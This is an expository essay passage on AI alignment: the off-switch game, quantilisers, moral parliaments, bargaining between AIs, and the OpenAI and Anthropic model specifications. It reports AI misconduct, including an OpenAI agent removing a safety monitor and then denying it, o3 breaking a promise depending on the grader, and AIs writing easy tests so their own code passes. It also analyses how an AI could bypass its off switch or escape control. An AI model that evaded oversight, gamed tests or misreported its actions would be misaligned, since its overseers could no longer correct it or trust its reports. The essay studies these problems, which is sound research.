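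Critics often object that a moral theory for machines leads to some outcome nobody wants. Oesterheld thought preference utilitarianism could easily answer this, because an AI that followed it wouldn't bring about an outcome nobody wants. If people want to govern themselves, for example, the AI will let them unless other preferences matter more. This answers complaints about a world that everyone would hate, but it doesn't help a minority when stronger or more numerous preferences outweigh theirs.

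Oesterheld also thought that moral standing comes in degrees and that mice and even bacteria have preferences of some strength. There are roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth and 10¹⁰ people, so bacteria would outweigh people unless each bacterium counted for less than 10⁻²⁰ of a person. If bacteria did outweigh people, an outcome that every human hates could score highest. Programmers could give bacteria no weight, but that would be a moral choice that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

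The formula must also specify when a wish counts. An AI scored on how many wishes it satisfies could still raise its score by giving Anna new wishes that are easier to satisfy. An AI scored only on her present wishes has no such reason to alter them, but it would keep pursuing them even after she had changed her mind for good reasons.

### Dividing confidence between moral theories

Programmers who can't decide which moral theory is right could give the AI some confidence in each. The simplest way to combine the theories resembles maximising expected utility. The AI multiplies each theory's score for an action by its confidence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

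Suppose the AI has 99% confidence in a theory that scores an action at −1,000, and 1% in a theory that scores it at +1,000,000. Both score doing nothing at 0. The total for the action is

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −990 + 10,000 = 9,010

so the AI goes ahead, although it is 99% sure that the action is wrong. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A superoptimiser would make it worse because it would search an enormous range of actions, including many on which some unlikely theory places huge stakes.

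The result also depends on how the theories' scales compare. If one unit on the extreme theory's scale were worth only a thousandth as much, its contribution would be 10 and the total would be −980. There is no generally accepted way to put the scores of different moral theories on one scale.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out a different method, which Bostrom (2009) had sketched as a "kind of metaphor". Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the AI's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the method can simply assume that imaginary delegates keep believing in the lottery.

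In the example, the extreme theory has one of the 100 delegates. That delegate could expect a 1% chance of getting the action, which is worth 10,000 on its own scale and −10 on the others' scales. The other 99 would therefore accept any compromise they rated better than −10, such as a much smaller version of the action. If the delegates found none, the 99 would vote the action down. The extreme theory's delegate can win a concession, but it can't take over by claiming that more is at stake.

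The parliament can also reach a decision that is few delegates' first choice. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner.

| Theory | Kira's confidence in it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of animals such as pigs matters, but not clams | 30% | Pasta with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
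| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Pasta with clams or lentil curry |

If Kira follows her most probable theory, she eats the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the pasta, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the parliament as a bargaining problem. A standard solution to such problems is to raise each side's gain to the power of its bargaining strength and choose the option with the highest product. Suppose two theories, held with 99% and 1% confidence, each want resources for a different project, and there are 100 units to share. If confidence sets bargaining strength and x units go to the first project, the AI maximises x^0.99 × (100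 − x)^0.01, which gives a split of 99 to 1. Multiplying all of the smaller theory's scores by a million multiplies every product by the same factor, so the split doesn't change. An AI that added up the weighted scores could instead give that theory all 100 units.

The parliament's way of resisting fanaticism can give it cyclic preferences, like those of the machine in the money pump. Suppose we have equal confidence in three theories, which rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The parliament then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. It could avoid this by settling every future decision in one bargain, but Newberry and Ord accept that this would be hopelessly complicated. A superoptimiser could manage a larger bargain than a person could, but its programmers would still have to choose the theories, the confidence in each and the rules of bargaining. If people care about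 something and the programmers forgot to include a theory that values it, no delegate would defend it.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, propose a parliament of separate AIs instead of imaginary delegates. They worry that a powerful AI might drop a moral belief after meeting a clever argument that evolution gave people the belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. They would give power only to a group of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of moral duties and a believer in common-sense morality. After reading invented evidence against the belief that early death is bad, they vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

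If each member had a 10% chance of wrongly voting to kill, and the votes were independent, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If all three shared the same weakness, they could all do so 10% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so asking them to play different roles may add little safety. Dale and Saad also suggest using different designs and training data, which is more promising. They suggest giving people a veto as well. They concede that the approach is poorly suited to situations such as combat or motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

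### Maximising less

An AI might be less dangerous if it were a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose a plan is good enough if it is expected to produce at least 90 tonnes of paperclips. A modest plan could meet that target, but so would turning the whole planet into paperclips, and the rule gives the satisficer no reason to prefer the modest plan. It might even build a maximiser, if that were the first acceptable plan it found.

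Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful method, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary, trusted decision-maker would take each action. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by base probability. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser running the paperclip factory would choose at random from the best 1% of what ordinary managers do.

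*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the risk of maximising flawed values with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice will probably be fine, but a maximiser with a flawed idea of a good apple might pick the rotten one every time.

As defined in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the quantiliser divides an action's base probability by q if the action is in the top fraction q. This limits how often it can take any rare action. The table shows the limit for an action that an ordinary manager would take once in a million decisions.

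| q | The quantiliser takes the action at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | once in 500,000 decisions |
| 0.1 | once in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | once in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | once in 100 |
| 0.000001 | every time |

The same reasoning limits the average damage. If ordinary managers cause £100 of damage per decision on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can cause at most £10,000 per decision on average, however badly its goal is specified. Lowering q makes the quantiliser better at its job but weakens this guarantee, and at a very low q it behaves almost like a maximiser.

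A quantiliser with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous action at each decision has a 63% chance of taking at least one over 10,000 decisions. Having it choose one long plan instead would avoid this accumulation of risk, but it would be picking from plans that ordinary people might produce, and they almost never produce one that works far better than anything people have tried. It also can't choose an action that has zero probability in the human behaviour it samples from. The quantiliser is safe largely because it rarely does anything a person wouldn't do, which also makes it a poor tool for curing diseases that people can't cure.

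*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Suppose 1% of ordinary factory managers secretly dump toxic waste in a river, and these managers have the lowest costs. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would then dump waste every time. The method protects much better against strange disasters than against common, profitable misconduct.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that limiting how strongly an AI optimises would be worthwhile, because it would weaken all of the AI's planning, including the harmless parts. A company that used it could lose customers to one that didn't. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead training encourages an AI to plan. Without such a limit, an AI that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn to write easy tests so that its program passes. In the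 method the paper describes, the AI gets no reward for later results, and an overseer approves or rejects each step on its merits. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments in 2025 that this could prevent such tricks. However, the AI will learn to take a useful step only if the overseer can recognise its value.

### An AI that isn't sure of its goal

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can change if the machine wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. In the paper's model, a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

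An example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a co-author of the model, shows why the robot might ask. A robot is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is therefore worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, more than booking immediately, because Alice refuses exactly the bookings that would be bad for her.

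Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person approves every good plan and blocks every bad one, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result doesn't depend on a separate rule about obeying the off switch, so the robot has no such rule to evade.

The robot's incentive to ask is fragile, though. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a second version of the example, in which the robot is fairly confident that Alice will like the hotel and thinks its value to her lies between −10 and 90. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises that only to 40.5. Neth points out that the robot might mishear her. The table shows how often it could mistake yes for no, or no for yes, before booking without asking became better.

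| Value of the hotel to Alice | Book now | Ask first | Error rate at which asking stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

As the robot becomes more certain of what Alice wants, it will tolerate fewer mistakes from her. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by asking, and any chance that she will answer wrongly is a reason to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. That is sensible with a toddler, but a superoptimiser might consider all humans similarly unreliable and refuse to let them switch it off.

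*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if people sometimes choose badly, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, especially if it has many options to choose from.

The incentive can also disappear when the person and the AI know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

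| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when the version is 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. The AI does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even an AI that wants only what the user wants and has a perfectly rational user can have a reason to bypass the off switch.

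Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI that knows everything the person knows has no incentive to defer. A superoptimiser that had studied people thoroughly would be close to this case. Giving the AI less information, or the person more, is not a reliable fix, because it can sometimes make the AI defer less. But if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can safely make the decision.

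Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that an AI with more to learn might still disable its off switch if it had another source of information. It could then learn what it needed from that source and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on both how accurate the AI's uncertainty is and what other sources it has. It also notes that nobody can work out a person's goals from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational they are. If Mary eats cake, she may want it, or she may want to avoid it and lack willpower. An AI that starts with the wrong assumption could become certain of the wrong goal and stop deferring to people.

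Neth gives another reason for doubt, which is that the proof assumes the AI maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI that pays special attention to worst cases may prefer not to learn something if the evidence might mislead it. Such caution might otherwise be good in a powerful AI, so two sensible safety measures can conflict.

Other researchers want the AI to be neutral about the switch instead of learning from it. Three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggest that this is difficult, because agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One way out is to drop completeness and leave a gap in the AI's preferences about when people switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,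 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for such gaps, combined with uncertainty about what people want. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can take absolute priority over another, so that no number of paperclips could make up for ignoring an order to shut down.

### What has to be right the first time

None of these methods lets developers start with just any goal. They differ in which mistakes someone could still correct later.

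| Method | What could still improve later | What must be right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Value extrapolation | The procedure itself, which can replace itself | A procedure good enough to find its own faults |
| Preference utilitarianism | The AI's beliefs about what each person wants | Whose preferences count, when, and how much |
| Parliament of moral theories | The compromises, as new options appear | The theories, the confidence in each, and the voting rules |
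| Parliament of AIs | The members, which people can replace | Enough variety that the members don't all fail together |
| Quantiliser | The goal and the base distribution, while people can still change them | A base distribution without common, serious harms |
| Uncertainty about the goal | The AI's estimate of what people want | How the AI learns from people, and what it considers possible |

Value extrapolation, preference utilitarianism and the parliament of moral theories could all guide an AI that nobody can stop, but then only the AI could correct its mistakes. A parliament of AIs, a quantiliser and an uncertain AI are safest while people can still step in, which means giving up part of the superoptimiser model. They are also easier to try out on weaker systems, such as present models, whose developers can revise their written constitutions. If a quantiliser dumps waste in a river because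 its base distribution is bad, a company that can still switch it off can correct the distribution once it finds the waste, whereas an unstoppable quantiliser would go on dumping.

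## Which moral theories look safe when power is shared or limited?

As long as people can correct an AI, its moral theory doesn't have to be right from the start. Most early research in machine ethics, the field concerned with giving machines moral principles, assumed that people could make such corrections. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) listed four assumptions behind that research and argued that they are much less likely to hold for a superintelligent machine. The table shows what each assumption allows people to do, and what a safe AI would need without it.

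| Assumption | What it allows people to do | What the AI needs without it |
|---|---|---|
| People design the AI and it can't alter itself | Rely on the design staying the same | A goal that it has no wish to rewrite |
| People are more powerful than the AI | Reward cooperation and punish harm | To want the same outcomes as people for their own sake |
| Tests closely resemble real use | Find faults before release | Motives that stay good as its abilities and circumstances change |
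| Development happens in small, supervised steps | Correct each version before building the next | A goal that is already right when its abilities suddenly jump |

The assumptions can fail one at a time. Suppose an AI that runs a factory cares only about profit. Dumping waste would earn it 10, but it would lose 50 if inspectors found out. If they discover 30% of dumping, the expected loss is 15, so the AI doesn't dump. If it gets better at hiding the waste and they discover only 10%, the expected loss falls to 5 and it starts dumping. Its values haven't changed, but people no longer have enough power to deter it from acting on them.

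Shulman and colleagues concluded that a superintelligence should choose actions by their expected results, using values that fully reflect humanity's. They thought a machine with only fixed responses to particular situations would handle new ones badly. Their standard is reasonable if all four assumptions fail together, as they do for a superoptimiser. A much less demanding standard could be enough for an AI that can rewrite itself but can't stop people from switching it off.

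People still have far more power than today's models, but it is already doubtful that a model's good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. OpenAI's o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader.

### Mistakes that people can correct

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that moral programming can make ethical behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He also thought that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. For instance, a bank might buy an honest AI and lose business to a competitor that chooses a dishonest one.

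The lack of a guarantee is alarming if nobody can stop the AI, but otherwise it is a familiar problem. Hospitals can't guarantee that their doctors will act ethically, so they rely on second opinions, complaints and courts to limit the harm.

The same moral mistake can do a little harm or a great deal, depending on who can look for it and act on what they find. Suppose an AI allocates hospital beds by a flawed rule that harms five patients a month, and a monthly review has a 50% chance of finding the fault. On average, the fault lasts two months and harms 10 patients. If each review has only a 10% chance of finding it, the fault lasts ten months on average and harms 50. If the AI can block the reviews, the harm continues indefinitely.

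When power is shared or limited, the apparent safety of some moral theories changes more than that of others. An AI that refused to help people have children, like the one in D'Alessandro's anti-natalist example, would be a nuisance in a fertility clinic, and the clinic would replace it. An AI that maximised pleasure could recommend films or plan holidays without doing much damage, because promoting an incomplete goal to a small extent usually does little harm.

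An AI that minimised suffering would still be dangerous at a hospital bedside. It might be excellent at relieving pain, but it could also give a lethal dose to a patient whose pain it couldn't relieve. Limiting its power would reduce the number of victims, but it wouldn't make the theory any better.

Satisfying people's desires also remains risky, because an AI can influence desires without much physical power. If millions of people talk to it every day, it might gradually make them want things that are easier to provide. The people meant to notice the fault might be among them, and their changed desires could make the result look like a success. That would make the fault hard to correct, since correction works best for harm that people can see and undo.

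### How two AIs would divide the world

What an AI does with its moral theory can also be limited by another AI of similar strength. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of resources and both get nothing if they can't agree. One wants to create as much pleasure as possible. It values resources in direct proportion to the amount, so 80 units are worth twice as much to it as 40. The other wants to keep a few cities safe and comfortable, and each extra unit helps less than the one before. It values resources at the square root of the amount, so 80 units are worth only 1.41 times as much to it as 40.

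In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that a bargain meets several plausible conditions only if the two sides choose the split with the highest product of their gains. If the pleasure AI gets x units, the product is x × √(100 − x), which is highest when x is about 67, leaving about 33 for the city AI.

If the split is equal, giving the pleasure AI one more unit raises its gain by 2% and lowers the city AI's by only about 1%, so the product goes up. At 67 and 33, both percentages are 1.5%, so no further change raises the product.

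If the pleasure AI were alone, it would take all 100 units. A single AI that cared about both aims and maximised the sum of the two values would give the cities only a quarter of a unit, because beyond that point another unit always adds more to the total when it goes to pleasure. The cities get a third of the resources in the bargain because their AI can refuse to agree.

This protection depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the pleasure AI could then seize some of the resources by force and the city AI would get nothing.

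| What the pleasure AI could seize | Its share in the bargain | The city AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33 |
| 30 | 77 | 23 |
| 60 | 87 | 13 |
| 90 | 97 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The city AI always gets a third of whatever the pleasure AI couldn't have seized. The bottom row shows the single all-powerful optimiser, and the rows above it show worlds where power is more evenly shared. There is no sharp boundary between the two models, and a moral theory that is tolerable in the top row can become steadily worse as its holder gains power.

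Moral theories also differ in how easy it is to make peace with an AI that follows them. To the pleasure AI, an even chance of winning all 100 units in a war is worth as much as getting 50 for certain. To the city AI, it is worth only as much as getting 25 for certain, since half of √100 is √25. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave the pleasure AI between 50 and 75 units to war. But an AI that thought it had an absolute duty to prevent every wrong in the world, and placed no value on preventing only some of them, would reject any division of territory and fight for even a small chance of complete control. An absolute duty is much safer when it limits only the AI's own conduct.

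As with a merger of two AIs' goals, the bargain is only as good as its enforcement.

### Law instead of shared values

Law, contracts and professional duties are poor candidates for a superoptimiser's goal, but they look much better when many agents with different values have to live together. They work much like the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. Two drivers with different religions can follow that rule without agreeing about anything else, and each can see whether the other is following it.

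Hanson argued for this approach in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, just after attending a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared the question to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees want friends nearby, low prices and protection from theft and violence, and have much less reason to care how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values.

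Hanson thought that once robots became vastly more capable than people, people would be like retirees, with few skills to sell but with property to live on. If people owned 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, their share would be ten times the size of the entire old economy. Hanson's main condition was that robots use the same law with people as they use among themselves. Robots that depended on property rights in their own dealings would then have some reason not to abolish people's.

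One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that any such law must effectively prevent the centralisation of power. This is the most important objection, because an AI that could defeat all the others wouldn't need the law to protect its own property. Another reader doubted that people who could make robots value obeying the law would stop there, when they could also make them value non-violence. A weak AI may not need to value the law, because it may obey out of fear of punishment, but an AI that nobody can punish will obey only if it values the law itself.

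Hanson also mentioned a risk in his own comparison, which is that a large number of immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which everyone else prospers. AIs that could vote, or that were very good at persuading voters, might take people's property without breaking any rule.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from law to social roles. It argues that an AI should meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. An AI accountant's job would be to follow the standards for accountants, never to decide what the whole world should be like. It would follow them even if a client preferred false accounts or the AI thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

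Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) question whether people would agree about values even if they were rational and well informed. They think communities stay together through shared conventions and ways of enforcing them, which can differ from place to place. If they are right, there might be little agreement for a procedure like coherent extrapolated volition to act on, but AIs that followed local norms could still be useful.

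### Unjust rules and people with nothing to trade

A society can enforce terrible rules effectively. In 1850 the US Congress passed a law that let officials order ordinary citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. Many citizens refused or pretended not to notice. An AI that always obeyed the law would have helped, and if such AIs had done all the enforcement, fewer people would have escaped. Law-based ethics must therefore allow some refusal, which brings back the question of which moral judgements an AI should trust.

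Bargaining also leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer or withhold. In the division of 100 units, farm animals and future generations get a share only if one of the two AIs cares about them. A person without property might do little better in Hanson's retirement scenario, especially if machines had pushed wages down.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, explains why this problem could spread to everyone. He thought human ethics grew out of a social contract that rests partly on people being roughly equal in intelligence, and that superintelligent machines would end that equality. A person can know about 200 people well, but a machine might know everyone in the world well and could use this knowledge to predict and manipulate politics. In the bargaining table, humanity would move from the top row towards the bottom.

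Hibbard wanted governments to require that machines value everyone's long-term happiness and give priority to the least happy, rather than rely on bargaining between people and machines. He borrowed this priority from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The priority protects people who have no bargaining power, because their claim depends on their need.

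But the rule can fail if someone is so ill that nothing could make them happier. The machine might spend everything on that person and neglect everybody else, or kill them to remove the lowest score. Hibbard suggested counting unhappy people as maximally unhappy after their deaths, so that killing them could never improve the result. This closes one loophole, but the need for it shows that much of the danger returns when a powerful machine has a score to raise. Hibbard thought that a political process would ultimately have to settle such questions.

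Rules also put those who follow them at a disadvantage when enforcement is weak. If inspectors discover only 10% of dumping, a factory that dumps waste gains 5 on average each time, while an honest factory gains nothing. Over many rounds, competition could favour the AIs with the fewest scruples. A contract between AIs needs an enforcer that can detect and punish violations, and that is strong enough to restrain every party without becoming an unstoppable power itself.

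### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its models a single moral theory to maximise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, is mostly an ethics of roles. It puts some fixed rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from the developer who builds a product, then from the user. If a developer sets up a model as a maths tutor that gives only hints, the model should keep giving hints even if a student demands the full solution.

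In that version OpenAI also forbids its models to have any goals beyond those that follow from their instructions. It rules out self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating resources, which closely match the drives that Omohundro expected AIs to develop. Models may not enforce law or morality on their own initiative either. They may use the benefit of humanity only to help interpret the rules, and must never act directly to bring it about without instructions. When two fixed rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default. A model that followed these rules would be very unlikely to start a moral crusade, though doing nothing can also cause harm.

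On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Care includes following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so norm-based ethics now has an explicit place in the document.

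The change is smaller than it may look. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the most important prohibitions and the ranking of instructions are essentially the same as before. But a new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models also mustn't evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden action.

The new version limits value extrapolation. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Yudkowsky's AI would have handed Fred box B because he would have chosen it with better information, whereas a model that followed OpenAI's rules would tell Fred where the diamond was and let him choose.

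Another change weakens a useful safeguard by letting users override the principle that models should limit the side effects of their actions. The principle still applies by default, but it used to be a fixed rule. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference. Limiting side effects resembles one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies for an incomplete goal, which is to leave everything the goal omits unchanged. Limiting them matters more as models act on their own for longer.

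Anthropic relies more on character and judgement. In the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, the company asks the model to treat ethics as an open subject and to take different moral theories seriously without committing to one. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them in new situations. But for now it wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of the model's own ethical views, in case training has given Claude bad values that no one has noticed.

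The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. These limit what Claude itself may do and are not goals to promote. For example, Claude must never help make a biological weapon, but it has no duty to prevent such weapons by any available means. This avoids one of D'Alessandro's routes to disaster, in which an AI harms people now to prevent worse violations later. Claude can always comply with every prohibition at once by refusing to act.

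Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could make those people unnecessary. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 help is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model replace them and all make the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 help is 90%. An AI that reliably refused would restore the safeguard that people have provided until now and make it more effective.

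OpenAI has similar prohibitions. The 2025 version of its Model Spec says that humanity should control how AI is used, and it forbids using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining participation in civic life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also rejects a future in which a few people control AI. However, the ban on enforcing morality covers whistleblowing, so a model that discovered a planned coup could refuse to help but should not report it on its own initiative. This protects people when the model has misunderstood what it saw, but it also means that no warning comes from the model when it is right.

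Both companies are writing for a world where people can still correct their models, and both try to keep it that way. Their documents require the models to keep accepting correction as they become more capable, but don't require the models' morals to be perfect.

### Whether the training carries over

A written rule helps only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new *Model Spec*. A week before the update, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Both actions conflict with values OpenAI had been trying to teach.

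Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with older Claude models suggest that teaching models reasons generalises better than teaching them answers. Training on ethical advice improved the models' own behaviour, while training on test-like cases didn't help outside the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

This supports Anthropic's decision to explain its principles, but the evidence comes from fictional dilemmas in which the models had no real power. No experiment can safely test whether a model still behaves well when nobody can stop it. The models might also have learned how a well-behaved AI acts in such stories, which would be less reliable than caring about the people involved.

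### A theory for either kind of world

Nobody knows how much power future AIs will have, so developers would ideally choose moral principles that are tolerable at any level of power. The table compares five approaches.

| Approach | While people can correct the AI | Among several AIs of similar strength | If nobody can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Mostly harmless in small tasks | It uses only its own share for pleasure | It uses everything for pleasure |
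| Minimise suffering | Useful for pain relief, but a danger to some patients | Rivals can protect themselves, but people under its control are at risk | It may kill everyone |
| Satisfy desires | It may manipulate the people who are meant to correct it | It may manipulate people whom no rival protects | It may rewrite what everyone wants |
| Duties that limit its own conduct | It refuses some jobs, and people find another way to do them | It keeps its promises but may lose to AIs that don't | Fairly safe, unless it uses force to prevent future wrongs |
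| Law, contracts and roles | About as good as the rules and their enforcement | Works well for those with bargaining power | Safe only if it values good laws for their own sake and won't rewrite them |

Developers could try to build the fairness of a bargain into the AI's goal. An unstoppable AI that maximised the product x × √(100 − x) would still give 67 units to pleasure and 33 to the cities, because this division best meets its goal. The product falls to zero if either side gets nothing, so the AI would never sacrifice one side completely. But the developers would still have to decide who takes part in the imaginary bargain. Anyone they forgot would have no protection, just like a value missing from the goal. And if one participant was so ill that no plan could help them, every plan would have a product of zero and the AI couldn't choose between the plans, which is much the same problem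 Hibbard met.

A more modest option is an AI that does limited jobs, stays within firm prohibitions and asks for approval before doing anything drastic. Such an AI is tolerable in more situations than one that follows a maximising moral theory, but it may be too passive to protect people from a less scrupulous AI.

How much freedom to give an AI therefore depends partly on how likely it is to escape control. Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 100. An AI that always asks for approval scores 60 whether or not others can restrain it. One that acts freely within the law scores 80 if others can restrain it and 10 if nobody can. If the chance that nobody can restrain it is p, the second AI's expected score is 80 − 70p, which is above 60 only when p is below about 29%. The threshold would be lower if the unrestrained outcome scored less than 10.

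Starting with the more cautious AI keeps the choice reversible, because developers can give it more freedom as they learn how it behaves. An AI that already has that freedom may become too powerful for anyone to restrict.

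## Would people be safer with one dominant AI or with many?

One way to stop an AI from becoming too powerful to restrict is to have several, each strong enough to check the others. Whether that would be safer for people is a separate question from whether it will happen. A fast takeoff might give one project control of the world, or competition might keep power divided, whether or not the result is safer for people.

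Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use their Lag-Attack-Defence model to estimate how likely one AI is to defeat the rest. They treat whether that outcome would be safer as a separate question. They tentatively judge that having many AIs is safer, so their policy advice favours it. They point out that readers who think one dominant AI would be safer can keep the model and reverse the advice.

### If one AI in ten is aligned

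Suppose each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many AIs survive, almost certainly about 10% of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome because people might survive even if only a minority of the AIs are aligned, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

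They say that people would need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't say how many that is, and the comparison between one AI and many depends on that number. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance of at least three is 7%, and the chance of at least five is 0.2%. The table shows how the chance of having enough aligned AIs depends on the share people need.

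| Share of AIs that must be aligned | One AI | Ten AIs | A hundred AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

So ten AIs are better than one only if one or two aligned AIs would be enough to protect people. Adding AIs makes the aligned share more predictable, which makes people safer if a small share is enough to protect them, but much less safe if they need a third or a half.

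One or two aligned AIs might be enough to protect people if the other AIs were divided among themselves. People who couldn't defeat any of the AIs might still decide a contest between two that were evenly matched. But if the unaligned AIs were all pursuing the same resources and could agree on how to share them, one aligned AI out of ten could face nine opponents.

The figures also assume that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', which is doubtful when developers use similar data and methods. If there were a 50% chance that all ten AIs turned out the same way, either all aligned or all unaligned, the chance of having at least one aligned AI would fall from 65% to 38%. But if people needed at least five aligned AIs, the chance of having enough would rise from 0.2% to 5%, because all ten would sometimes be aligned together.

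Having some aligned AIs for certain can be better for people than a small chance that a single dominant AI is aligned. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the AIs have 100 units of resources in total, and the value to people is the square root of the units that aligned AIs hold. With one AI, people have a 10% chance of getting the value of all 100 units, so the expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1. With many AIs that divide the resources equally, aligned AIs hold about 10 units, which gives a value of about 3.2. A war between the AIs would have to destroy 90% of the resources before having one AI was equally good.

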